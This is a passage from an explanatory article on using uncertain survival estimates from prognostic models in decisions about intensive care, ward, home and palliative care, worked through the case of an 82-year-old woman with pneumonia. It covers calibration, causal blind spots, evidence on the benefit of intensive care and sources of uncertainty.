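# Acting on an Uncertain Survival Estimate: Automated Decisions about Intensive Care, Discharge and Palliative Care

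## The decision, the patient and the system

A prognostic model is a formula or learned system that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a future outcome, such as surviving an illness. Intensive care doctors have used such models since the 1980s, at first mostly to compare groups of patients. Many hospitals now run them directly on individual patients' electronic records while doctors are still deciding what to do. The estimate then becomes one basis for deciding where a patient should go and how much treatment she should have, although nobody at the bedside may know how good it is.

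Suppose an 82-year-old woman who lives alone comes to an emergency department with pneumonia. Despite oxygen through a mask, her breathing has become faster and more labored over four hours. She can still answer questions, and her daughter is with her. A model that uses the hospital's records estimates her chance of survival at 37 percent. Her doctors can send her to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, and they must also decide whether to talk with her about palliative care.

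### What each place offers her, and what it costs

The intensive care unit (ICU) gives continuous monitoring and organ support, such as mechanical ventilation (a machine that breathes for the patient, usually through a tube in the windpipe). *ICU Admission, Discharge, and Triage Guidelines* (Nates, Nunnally and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Society of Critical Care Medicine, grades hospital units by how many patients each nurse has, how often staff check patients and what treatments the unit can give. The first three rows below follow that scheme, and the last adds home for comparison.

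| Place | Patients per nurse | Checks | Typical treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU | 1 or 2 | Hourly, or continuous through a line in an artery | Ventilation through a tube, drugs that hold up blood pressure, continuous dialysis |
| Intermediate unit | Up to 3 | Every 2 to 4 hours | Breathing support through a mask, drug infusions |
| Ward | Up to 5 | Every 4 hours at most | Antibiotics into a vein, laboratory tests, X-rays |
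| Home | No nurse on site | Visits or telephone calls | Tablets, oxygen, medicines for comfort |

If she tires, ICU staff can take over her breathing within minutes, whereas a ward nurse with four other patients may not find out for some hours.

It is harder to say whether the ICU saves patients like her. Patients in ICUs die more often than patients on wards because doctors send the sickest there, so a direct comparison is misleading. To avoid this problem, Valley and colleagues (2015), in *Association of Intensive Care Unit Admission with Mortality among Older Patients*, used where patients lived. Among 1.1 million older Americans with pneumonia, those who lived near a hospital that used its ICU freely went to intensive care more often (36 percent against 23 percent). For about 13 percent of patients, distance alone seemed to determine whether they went to the ICU. In that group, 14.8 percent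 of those in the ICU died within 30 days, against 20.5 percent on the ward, according to HealthManagement.org's summary, *Study Admitting Borderline Pneumonia Patients Is Beneficial*. These were borderline cases, most of whom would have lived in either place, and a patient with a 37 percent chance is much sicker. A Japanese comparison from 2021, *Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients*, is closer to her condition if she needs a ventilator. Among 4,982 matched pairs of ventilated pneumonia patients, the rate of death in hospital within 30 days was about 7 percentage points lower in ICUs than in high-dependency units, which resemble the intermediate unit in the table.

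A randomized trial in very old patients found, by contrast, that recommending intensive care more often did not lower deaths at six months. Guidet, Leblanc and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Systematic Intensive Care Unit Triage on Long-term Mortality*, assigned 24 French hospitals either to recommend the ICU for every critically ill patient of 75 or over who met the entry criteria, or to continue their usual practice. The trial included 3,036 patients, and the recommendation raised the share admitted to the ICU from 34 to 61 percent. By six months, 45 percent had died in the hospitals with the recommendation and 39 percent in the others, but after the researchers adjusted for the sicker patients in the first group, the relative difference was 5 percent and not statistically significant. The trial covered many illnesses besides pneumonia, and bedside doctors made the final decision on each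 admission. It therefore tested a policy, and does not rule out that some of the additional ICU patients benefited while others were harmed.

Intensive care can harm patients physically and mentally. *Neurological Complications in Intensive Care Units* (2026) cites a systematic review in which 40 percent of patients developed muscle or nerve weakness in the ICU, including cases detected only by electrical tests. It also reports that patients who develop delirium, an acute state of confusion, die in hospital about twice as often as those who do not. *Hospital-Acquired Disability as a Predictor of Functional Decline in ICU Survivors* (2025) followed 357 Japanese patients who had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator, and 45 percent met its definition of functional decline three months after going home. Neither source has a ward group for comparison, and some of this harm comes from the illness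 rather than the ICU. The risk still matters a good deal to a woman who lives alone, because she may value returning to her own home more than a few added months of life.

On the ward, she would avoid most of that and her daughter could sit with her, but rescue would be slower. At home, she would have her own bed and routine, but her only rescue would be an ambulance. Because her breathing is getting worse, doctors would normally send her home only if she preferred comfort to further hospital treatment.

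### Who decides today

People decide who is admitted to intensive care, usually two doctors and sometimes the patient. In the usual process described in *Caring for the critically ill patients over 80* (2018), the treating doctor contacts an intensive care specialist, and together with the patient and relatives they consider whether intensive care would help. The specialist then has to state whether the patient is eligible. *Triage of Critically Ill Patients* (2023) explains that the specialist may refuse a patient who is too well to need the unit or too sick to benefit from it. Bassford (2017), in *Decisions regarding admission to the ICU and international initiatives*, lists reasons that can justify a refusal: the patient may not want the treatment, its burden may outweigh the benefit, or the beds and staff may be needed elsewhere.

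A survival estimate helps doctors weigh the burden and benefit of treatment, but it doesn't show what the patient wants. Nates and colleagues advise against using a score alone to decide the level of care, because scores do not predict individual deaths accurately. For patients over 80, they recommend that doctors consider other illnesses, the severity of the current illness, earlier independence and the patient's wishes, not age itself.

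Practice falls short of this. In the French hospitals that continued usual care, Guidet and colleagues found a record of doctors asking the patient's opinion about the ICU in only 14 percent of cases. Of the 220 patients asked, 32 were against it and 43 had no opinion. Families were against it about twice as often as patients. These were not always the same cases, but the difference is some reason for the doctors to ask the woman herself while she can still answer, and not only her daughter.

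They may also raise palliative care, which aims at comfort and the patient's own goals. She can have it alongside antibiotics, oxygen or even a ventilator, or instead of them. *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and colleagues, 2026), a new guideline from the same American society, suggests involving palliative care services early for critical care patients at high risk of dying, though the panel rated the evidence as very uncertain. Palliative care is different from withdrawing life support, which means stopping a treatment without which doctors expect the patient to die. Withdrawal cannot become a question for this woman until she is on such a treatment. A system's prompt to discuss palliative care is therefore not a recommendation to give up on her, and a hospital that treats palliative care and withdrawal as the same thing will tend to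 hold that discussion too late.

### How a model arrives at 37 percent

The builders of a prognostic model start from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. They choose the inputs, such as age, blood pressure and oxygen level, and then fit a weight to each one so that the formula's output matches what happened as closely as possible. The classical method is logistic regression. It adds up the weighted inputs into a total, z, and converts the total into a probability:

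p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of zero gives a 50 percent chance of survival. The woman's 37 percent corresponds to a total of about −0.53. If a new blood result carried a weight of −0.5, her total would fall to about −1.03 and her chance of survival to 26 percent.

Severity scores work in this way. The best known are APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) and SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score). According to *Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients* (Beil, Moreno and colleagues, 2024), both combine age and long-term illness with the circumstances of admission and signs of organ failure in the first 24 hours in the ICU. Age counts heavily. In SAPS 3, being 70 or older adds more points than having cancer or cirrhosis. The scores also require a patient who is already in intensive care, which makes them awkward to use for deciding whom to admit.

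SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) is simpler. It grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, and staff can repeat it daily and use the change in the score to judge how a patient is responding to treatment. Converting the score into a probability requires a further model.

Machine learning widens the range of inputs. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, and neural networks can take in hundreds of measurements from the hospital record and find combinations that no one specified beforehand. Most recently, researchers have begun training language models on the notes that doctors and nurses write. Beil and colleagues point out that these notes contain information about professional habits and the course of care that classical models leave out. A nurse's remark that the patient "looks exhausted" may be more informative than another blood pressure reading. But all of these methods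 learn from the outcomes of earlier patients under the treatment they received, so the 37 percent depends on an unstated assumption about her treatment too.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination describe how well such a model performs. A model is well calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies, so that about 37 in 100 patients with an estimate of 37 percent survive. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. Its usual measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

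Take 100 patients with pneumonia, 37 of whom survive. Fifty were fairly strong before they fell ill, and 30 of these live. The other fifty were frail, and 7 of them live. Three imaginary models give these estimates:

| Model | Estimate for each strong patient | Estimate for each frail patient | Survivors predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 37% | 37 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% | 14% | 37 | 0.75 |
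| C | 30% | 7% | 18.5 | 0.75 |

Model A is calibrated, since 37 of the 100 patients with an estimate of 37 percent do survive, but it cannot tell one patient from another. Model C ranks patients exactly as well as Model B and yet predicts half the true number of survivors. Halving every estimate leaves the order unchanged, and the AUC depends on nothing but order. (For B and C there are 37 × 63 = 2,331 pairs of a survivor and a non-survivor. The survivor has the higher estimate in 1,290 pairs and the same estimate in 901, which gives 1,740.5 out of 2,331, or 0.75.)

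The concern here is that the woman's 37 percent could have come from Model A. It would then pass a calibration test even though it was only the average for everyone with pneumonia. Model B would have given her either 60 or 14 percent.

Real models show both faults. Beil and colleagues fitted SOFA-based models to younger ICU patients and applied them to 5,252 patients aged 80 or over. The models underestimated deaths across part or all of the range, so they would tend to overestimate an 82-year-old's chance of survival. The same review cites a language model that used the notes of almost 400,000 hospital patients to predict death in hospital, with an AUC of 0.95. The model ranked patients very well, but most people in a general hospital are in little danger, and it is easier to tell them from the dying than to rank patients who are all gravely ill. A high AUC can also leave a particular patient's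 survival uncertain. In one of the review's simulations, the AUC is 0.8, yet mildly frail patients have exactly a 50 percent chance of survival.

### Four levels of authority

How much harm a bad estimate can do depends on what the system is allowed to do with it. At the lowest level of authority, the system shows a number, which a clinician who doubts it can ignore. At the next level, it sends an alert that interrupts someone. Above that, it summons staff or places an order, so people start work before any clinician has reviewed the case. At the highest level, it decides whether the woman goes to the ICU, the ward or home.

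Software that estimates a patient's risk or alerts staff is now an ordinary product. In 2019, Beil, Proft and colleagues wrote in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* that medicine had no AI system for prognostication in routine use. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) list 26 AI products approved for use in the ICU. Many read scans or heart tracings, but Pacmed Critical estimates the risk of death or return to the ICU within seven days, and the T3 platform alerts staff when a patient's oxygen supply is inadequate. Approval does not show how many hospitals use these products. Pennic (2026) reported in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey has connected a risk score in its records system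 directly to its rapid response teams, the critical care staff who come to ward patients who are getting worse.

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a hospital where a system decides ICU placement without a clinician. Freyer and colleagues found no approved system that coordinates care across an ICU, and the approved products they describe mostly leave the final decision to staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2026) describes such software as decision support "without legal autonomy". Research on language models has not let them decide placement either. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Admission Indications*, a registry entry that Tundra Space reproduces, describes a Turkish study of 624 emergency patients that compared ChatGPT-4o's predictions with decisions doctors had already made. In a planned trial of 1,000 patients, which Syfrah lists,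 a model's advice will go to the ICU admitting team "for consideration".

The absence is not quite proof. Freyer and colleagues note that narrow systems with some autonomy do exist, and that purely administrative software, such as bed-allocation tools, usually falls outside medical device rules. A hospital could give such a tool real power over where patients are placed without the tool appearing in any device register.

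For now, the woman's 37 percent estimate goes to a doctor. Suppose doctors in two hospitals see the same estimate for her. In the first hospital, the model has been accurate for thousands of local patients in their eighties, and it has all her test results. In the second, the model was trained on younger patients in another country, and half her results are missing. What should the doctor, or a system acting in the doctor's place, do differently in the second hospital?

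## Saying what the survival estimate means

No one can judge how good the woman's estimate is without knowing what it estimates. A "37 percent chance of survival" leaves open how long she would survive, in what condition, and with what treatment. Two models can both be well calibrated and still give her very different numbers because their builders made different choices about these points.

### Until when, and in what condition

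Many hospital models predict whether a patient will leave hospital alive, because hospitals already record that outcome. But discharge has no fixed date. In Guidet and colleagues' French trial of intensive care for older patients, those who left alive had stayed an average of 16.8 days in the hospitals that recommended the ICU and 13.6 days in the others. A patient who dies in a nursing home a week after discharge counts as a survivor, so a hospital that moves dying patients out early will appear to save more patients.

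A fixed period avoids this problem, but its length matters. *Burden of pneumococcal pneumonia requiring ICU admission in France* reports on 1,665 ICU patients, of whom 22.8 percent died in hospital within 28 days and 32.3 percent within a year. Deaths at home would add to both figures. Long follow-up also leaves some patients' outcomes unknown. In *Trends, Predictors, and Outcomes of Monitored Acute Care Unit Admissions*, 5.8 percent of older patients had died a week after entering a closely monitored unit, and at least 22.3 percent had died after a year. The study had no one-year data for a further 23.9 percent, so the true one-year death rate could be from 22 to 46 percent.

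The choice of period can change a trial's conclusion. Guidet and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths at six months, but after adjustment for how sick the patients were, the risk of dying in hospital was a statistically significant 18 percent higher where hospitals recommended the ICU.

Survival does not mean recovery either. According to *Hospitalization of very old critically ill patients in medical intermediate care units*, close to 40 percent of ICU patients aged 80 or over die within a year, and only a quarter of the survivors regain their former independence. That leaves about 15 in 100 alive and as independent as before. The French trial measured independence in six activities: bathing, dressing, using the toilet, moving from bed to chair, continence and eating. In the hospitals that followed their usual practice, 60 percent of the survivors assessed at six months had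 become less independent in at least one of them.

The table below uses these results to show how much the definition of survival matters. The second column gives outcomes in the usual-practice hospitals. The last two columns apply the same proportions to the woman, first assuming that her 37 percent is the chance of leaving hospital alive, and then assuming that it is the chance of surviving six months.

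| Outcome | French patients | Woman, if 37% is for discharge | Woman, if 37% is for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves hospital alive | 79% | 37% | 47% |
| Alive at six months | 61% | 29% | 37% |
| Alive at six months with no loss in the six activities | about 25% | 12% | 15% |

The proportions are only a rough guide. The trial excluded patients with active cancer or severe dependence, and most of its patients had a better outlook than she does, so the bottom row probably overstates her chances. Even so, a woman who lives alone might accept a ventilator for a 37 percent chance of returning to her old life but refuse it for a 12 percent chance. From here on, her 37 percent means her chance of being alive in six months.

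### The treatment behind the number

Suppose that the 37 percent applies if she goes to the ICU, and that on the ward her chance would be 25 percent. A model trained on past patients, without regard to where doctors sent them, would normally produce neither figure. Its estimate is an average over the care that similar patients happened to receive:

p(past care) = q × p(ICU) + (1 − q) × p(ward)

Here q is the share of similar patients who went to the ICU. This share varies widely between hospitals. *Hospital Strain and Variation in Sepsis ICU Admission Practices and Associated Outcomes* (Anesi, Dress and colleagues, 2023) covers 90,150 emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 27 US hospitals. None of them needed a ventilator or drugs to maintain their blood pressure on arrival. The average probability of going to the ICU was 4.9 percent at one hospital and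 61.2 percent at another. If the woman's chances of survival in the ICU and outside it were the same at both hospitals, a model trained at the first would give her about 26 percent and a model trained at the second would give the same woman about 32 percent.

The calculation also assumes that doctors chose which patients with similar records to send to the ICU more or less by chance. In practice, they may send the patient who looks worse, or the one who seems strong enough to benefit, for reasons that are never recorded. Past patients' outcomes in the ICU and on the ward are then a poor guide to how she would do in either place.

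### The asthma case

The best-known example of this problem concerns her own illness, pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that examined whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

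A doctor would expect the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real. Doctors had usually admitted patients with asthma directly to the ICU, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia. The models therefore learned to associate asthma with survival and treated it as a sign of low risk. If a hospital had followed the original plan, it would have sent asthma patients home because earlier patients had done well with intensive care.

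Ordinary accuracy tests do not detect this kind of error. The patients in the test data had received the same aggressive care as those in the training data, so the asthma rule improved predictions for them too, and it would have failed only after a hospital acted on it.

The project's researchers chose to use logistic regression on patients instead of the neural networks. Logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and set it to zero or reverse it. They also knew ways to repair the neural networks, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive especially aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk.

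Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data from 14,199 of these patients using a newer type of model that people can inspect one input at a time. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Being able to inspect the model helps only when somebody recognizes the pattern as wrong. Removing asthma from the formula does not show how many patients with asthma would have died at home. The records contained little evidence about that because doctors had usually kept such patients in hospital.

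### Causal blind spots

Treatment can make a model's estimates misleading in several other ways. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls these "causal blind spots" and groups them by how the model's builders handled treatment. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the final version in September 2025.

Some model builders ignore treatment, as in the asthma case. QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, has the same weakness. General practitioners use it to decide whether to prescribe statins, but some people in its data started taking statins during those ten years, so it may underestimate a patient's risk without them.

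Other builders include treatment as an input, but this often does not solve the problem. For example, a New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people gives a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine an 11 percent risk of heart disease within five years. If a doctor changes the entry for medicine to "no", the estimate falls to 8 percent. The medicine almost certainly did not cause the extra risk. Doctors had prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include. A hospital model with "ICU" among its inputs could go wrong in the same way and show a better chance of survival when the doctor changes the entry to "ward".

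Researchers also often train models only on patients who received the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted death in patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who were already on the machine, although 11 aimed mainly to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model cannot estimate what would happen without the machine. Similarly, severity scores developed on ICU patients cannot estimate what would happen if a patient were on the ward instead.

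Choosing patients by what happened to them later causes a related problem. *Initial Ward Admission Followed by Early Respiratory Intermediate Care Transfer* compares patients who went straight from the emergency department to a respiratory intermediate unit with patients who first spent up to 48 hours on a ward. Those who started on the ward were more likely to die, even after adjustment for severity. But the study included only patients who reached the intermediate unit, so it left out everyone who recovered on the ward. The researchers warn against concluding that the ward caused the deaths.

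Finally, a model may include something that the treatment has already changed. During the covid-19 pandemic, an analysis of more than 17 million British health records appeared to show that smokers were less likely to die of the disease. But the analysis included lung disease as an input, and since smoking causes lung disease, some of the harm from smoking was counted as harm from lung disease. French policymakers came close to leaving smokers out of measures to protect people at high risk. In the woman's case, an oxygen reading taken after an hour on a ventilator would cause the same problem, because it reflects the machine as well as her lungs.

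Van Geloven and colleagues point out that bigger datasets and more flexible models do not correct these errors. They say developers should specify at the start which decision a model will support, and tell its users which treatment the prediction assumes.

### Predicting under a specified treatment

They instead recommend "prediction under interventions", which means a separate estimate for each treatment the doctor is considering. For the woman, this would be one chance of survival if she goes to the ICU and another if she goes to the ward.

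A randomized trial would make this fairly simple. If researchers randomly assigned patients like her to the ICU or the ward, they could fit an ordinary prognostic model to each group, because the groups would differ only by chance at the start. But trials are usually small and have strict entry rules, and many doctors would consider it unethical to randomize a patient this sick.

Researchers therefore mostly work from hospital records and try to correct for the way doctors chose. One method gives more weight to patients who went somewhere unusual for people like them. If only one in five patients with a certain set of measurements went to the ward, each of those ward patients counts five times, standing in for the four who went to the ICU. After weighting, both groups resemble the full set of patients, and the researchers can train a model on each. The results are right only under certain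 assumptions:

- The records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's survival. If doctors noticed frailty but did not write it down, the weights will be wrong.
- Some patients of every relevant kind went to each place.
- "ICU" and "ward" each mean much the same treatment for everyone. An ICU stay with a ventilator and one without it are different treatments.
- The inputs come from before the decision.

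The second assumption fails for the option of sending the woman home. Patients as sick as she is who go home have normally chosen comfort care, so their survival reflects that choice as well as the discharge. No weighting can turn it into an estimate for a patient who goes home with full treatment.

"No treatment" also needs a definition. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) compares several models for decisions that doctors repeat over time. Some estimate the risk if the patient stays untreated, and others estimate the risk under a strategy of "do nothing". These are different quantities, so a model can estimate one correctly and mislead a reader who needs the other. Similarly, the 25 percent estimate for the patient on the ward could assume that she stays there whatever happens, or that staff move her to the ICU if she gets worse. The second assumption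 is closer to what hospitals do and would usually give the higher figure.

Testing such a model is harder than testing an ordinary one, since no patient goes to both places. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* first estimates how long patients would have lived under the other treatment strategy, then calculates calibration and AUC from those estimates. This is reasonable, but errors in the estimates can make a poor model look good.

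A more limited method adjusts a model for use in a hospital that treats patients differently from the one where it was built. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) describes how to predict outcomes if, for instance, only 10 percent of patients could receive a treatment. This amounts to changing q in the formula above. The method could correct the average in a hospital with few ICU beds, but the woman's doctors would still need the two separate figures.

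### Three patients with the same estimate

Treatment benefit is the difference between those two figures. In the invented example below, three patients each have a 37 percent chance of survival in the ICU. The woman is the second patient.

| Patient | Survival in the ICU | Survival on the ward | Benefit of the ICU | ICU admissions per additional survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37% | 35% | 2 points | 50 |
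| Second (the woman) | 37% | 25% | 12 points | about 8 |
| Third | 37% | 7% | 30 points | about 3 |

A model that predicts only survival in the ICU cannot distinguish these patients, although the case for intensive care differs greatly between them. An ICU stay carries a high risk of delirium and weakness. It adds almost nothing to the first patient's chance of survival but accounts for most of the third patient's. Where a hospital should set the threshold is discussed later.

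Ranking patients by risk does not rank them by how much treatment would help them. A patient may be at high risk because of an illness that the treatment cannot change. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) found that, in a program to keep patients from returning to hospital, those at highest risk were not necessarily those the program helped most.

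Even a correct estimate of a 12-point benefit is an average over patients with the same measurements. Of 100 such patients, the ICU might save 12 and harm no one, or it might save 17 and cause the deaths of 5 who would have lived on the ward, for example through a catheter infection. No study can show which group the woman belongs to.

### What is known about the benefit of intensive care

The French trial is the strongest evidence for older patients because the researchers assigned whole hospitals at random, but it is a weak test of a benefit like hers. The recommendation raised ICU admissions by 27 in every 100 patients, so the other 73 could hardly benefit from it. If those 27 additional patients had each gained 12 points, total deaths would have fallen by only about 3 in 100. Guidet and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall of 6 in 100, which would have required a gain of about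 22 points in those patients.

The result counts somewhat against a large average benefit. After adjustment, the plausible range at six months was from 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 6 more. Two fewer deaths would raise survival among the additional ICU patients by about 8 percentage points, less than 12. But the adjustment may not have fully accounted for the sicker patients in the hospitals with the recommendation. Also, only 250 of the 3,036 patients had severe pneumonia as their first diagnosis.

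Other researchers have looked for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a patient's health, called an instrumental variable, influences where she goes. According to Anesi and colleagues, this variable must strongly affect ICU admission, have no other effect on the patient's outcome, and be unrelated to the other causes of that outcome. The American study of older pneumonia patients used distance as the instrumental variable, and its estimated benefit of about 6 points had a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.9 to 10.6 points. *Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients*, the Japanese comparison of ventilated pneumonia patients, found a benefit of 10.1 points in a similar analysis by distance, somewhat more than the 7 points from matching. Both results could be true alongside the French one, since intensive care may postpone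 some deaths beyond 30 days without preventing them.

Grieve, O’Neill and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients*, came closest to estimating the benefit for particular kinds of patient. Using data from 49 British hospitals, they compared ward patients whom doctors had assessed when many ICU beds were free with similar patients assessed when few were. The share of patients who went to the ICU was 43 percent when many beds were free and 33 percent when few were. They focused on patients whose transfer depended on how many beds were free, and used them to infer how much unrecorded traits such as frailty had influenced the doctors.

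The choice of method reversed the result:

| Comparison | Difference in deaths within 28 days, ICU against ward |
|---|---|
| Raw figures | 13.1 points higher |
| Adjusted for recorded differences | 7.4 points higher |
| Using free beds as the natural experiment | 4.9 points lower (from 26.4 lower to 16.6 higher) |

A model that adjusted only for the recorded differences would thus have recommended against the ICU for patients whom it may help. The natural experiment is far from conclusive, because its interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Grieve and colleagues also estimated the benefit by age and by NEWS, a British score from 0 to 20 for how far a patient's vital signs are from normal. For patients of 75 or over with a score above 6, the ICU lowered deaths by an estimated 11.6 points. That happens to be close to the woman's 12, but the interval ran from 39 points fewer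 deaths to 15.8 points more. For patients of the same age with scores below 5, the estimated reduction was only 1 point. These figures are a reason not to refuse intensive care on age alone, but they are much too uncertain to show that a particular patient will gain 12 points.

Doctors seem to select patients who stand to gain already. In the British data, the estimated benefit was about 10 points for patients who went to the ICU, while those who did not go would have done about 3 points worse there. Neither estimate was precise. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) used British health service data to estimate how deaths would change if doctors admitted somewhat more or somewhat fewer patients. Estimated deaths were lowest at the existing admission rate. If this is right, a system that overrode doctors' choices would need good evidence that it predicts benefit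 better than they do.

Unlike analyses that find a benefit, *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* found that admission had no significant effect on deaths in hospital. It covered 8,201 patients whom doctors had proposed for intensive care, and used the specialty of the deciding physician as a natural experiment.

Recent American research gives two conflicting averages for the woman. *Identifying Patient Subgroups and Processes of Care that Cause Outcome Differences*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's PAIR Center, reports that mortality was 3.8 percentage points higher among patients with acute respiratory failure who went to the ward first, but 5.1 points higher among patients with sepsis who went to the ICU first. A woman with pneumonia and worsening breathing could easily belong to both groups, as did 29 percent of the sepsis patients. A Japanese study, *Mortality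 analysis among sepsis patients in and out of intensive care units*, found lower mortality among sepsis patients in the ICU, but it matched patients by their recorded traits and so could not rule out differences that the records missed.

The benefit of ICU care may depend on the hospital as well as the diagnosis. When Anesi and colleagues analyzed their 27 hospitals separately, sepsis patients' odds of death in the ICU ranged from about one-sixth to more than four times the odds on the ward. Chance explains part of this spread, since some hospitals had only a few hundred patients and the intervals were very wide. To look for other causes, Anesi, Glassman and colleagues (2025), in *An explanatory mixed-methods study of "ICU net benefit"*, interviewed 118 doctors, nurses and administrators at four hospitals where the benefit of the ICU was especially high or low. Where it was low, the wards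 had particularly active rapid response teams and staff watched more closely for patients who were getting worse. Such teams may provide much of the ICU's care on the ward without the harms of an ICU stay.

Four hospitals are too few to prove that explanation. The PAIR Center is now studying admissions to 29 hospitals from 2013 to 2023 to find out which patients and which kinds of care account for the differences. If the explanation is right, the woman's benefit from the ICU depends partly on the ward she would otherwise go to. On a ward with a good rapid response team, her chance of survival might be 32 percent instead of 25. The ICU would then add 5 percentage points instead of 12, but the doctor couldn't tell this from a model that showed only her 37 percent chance in the ICU.

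## Measuring how sure the estimate is

Suppose the hospital has settled that its estimate of 37 percent refers to the woman's chance of being alive in six months if she goes to the ICU. Her daughter asks the doctor how sure he is. She may want to know whether her mother will live, which no model can determine. She may also want to know whether 37 percent is the right figure, or whether it could as easily be 20 or 55. Statisticians have several ways to answer this second question, but each is incomplete.

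### Chance, and doubt about the chance

Someone who knows that a bag holds 37 white balls and 63 black ones still can't say which color they will draw. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains even when the exact risk is known. Someone who has only watched 20 draws is also unsure how many of the balls are white. This doubt about the risk itself is epistemic uncertainty, and more draws will reduce it.

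For a yes-or-no outcome, aleatoric uncertainty depends only on the probability p. Its usual measure is the variance, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50 percent. At 37 percent it is 0.233, so the woman's outcome is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, however good the estimate is.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that every patient belongs to countless groups. The woman is over 80, has pneumonia and lives alone, and each combination of such facts has its own survival rate. None of these rates is uniquely hers, so her "true risk" can only mean the survival rate among patients who match her on the measurements the model uses. A model with other inputs would be estimating the rate for a different group.

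### Where the doubt comes from

Barreñada and colleagues divide doubt about the risk into estimation, model and applicability uncertainty, and split the last into two parts.

| Uncertainty | Source | The woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | The training data contain a limited number of patients | Few of them were over 80 and breathing this fast |
| Model | Developers could reasonably have made other choices | A random forest might give her 30 percent, a logistic regression 37 |
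| Applicability: data | Hospitals define, measure and record things differently | One hospital counts breaths by hand, another uses a monitor |
| Applicability: population | Patients and their care differ between places and years | The model learned from younger patients in another country |

Missing data cause similar trouble within a single patient's record. In the earlier example, one abnormal blood result lowered the woman's chance from 37 to 26 percent. If the laboratory has not yet reported that result, the software must fill in a value. Filling in "normal" gives 37 percent, and filling in an average gives a figure in between. An interval that treats the filled-in value as a real measurement will be too narrow. It also matters why the result is missing, because doctors in one hospital may order the test for everyone and doctors in another only when they are worried. A wrong value is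 worse than a missing one because nothing in the output reveals the error. If an oxygen sensor has slipped off her finger, the model processes the false reading like any other number.

Her diagnosis may also be wrong, since heart failure can cause similar breathlessness. Suppose her doctors think pneumonia is 70 percent likely and heart failure 30 percent. Suppose also that her chance of survival would be 31 percent with pneumonia and 51 percent with heart failure. The average is 0.7 × 31 + 0.3 × 51 = 37 percent. An interval of 35 to 39 percent around that average would exclude both of the figures that could apply to her.

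### How large each kind can be

To compare these sources, Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumor was cancerous. They combined 33 ways of building a model, 6 ways of measuring tumors and handling missing data, and 3 hospitals that supplied training patients. That made 594 versions, and they trained each on 100 random samples. They applied every model to the same 100 women and recorded, for each woman, the range that held the middle 95 percent of her estimates.

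| Patients in each training sample | Average range, only the sample varies | Average range, everything varies |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points |

Training on more patients nearly eliminated estimation uncertainty but barely reduced the remaining uncertainty. For one woman, the models trained on 10,000 patients gave estimates that covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. The average AUC, which measures how well the models ranked patients, was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the disagreement between models.

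The experiment concerned a diagnosis rather than survival, and the larger samples came from synthetic data modeled on real patients. A careful developer would also have rejected some of the 594 versions. But all the versions used the same six inputs, and three hospitals capture little of the variation worldwide, so Barreñada and colleagues think they probably understated the problem. They also argue that such a model can still benefit patients as a group, though this leaves open whether its uncertainty should change the choice for one patient.

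### Refitting the model

The most widely applicable way to measure estimation uncertainty is the bootstrap, which imitates what would have happened if the developers had started with a different sample of patients:

1. Draw patients at random from the training records, putting each one back after the draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear twice or more, and others not at all.
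2. Build the model again on this sample by exactly the same procedure, including the choice of inputs.
3. Apply the new model to the woman and record her estimate.
4. Repeat this at least 200 times. The range that holds the middle 95 percent of her estimates is her uncertainty interval.

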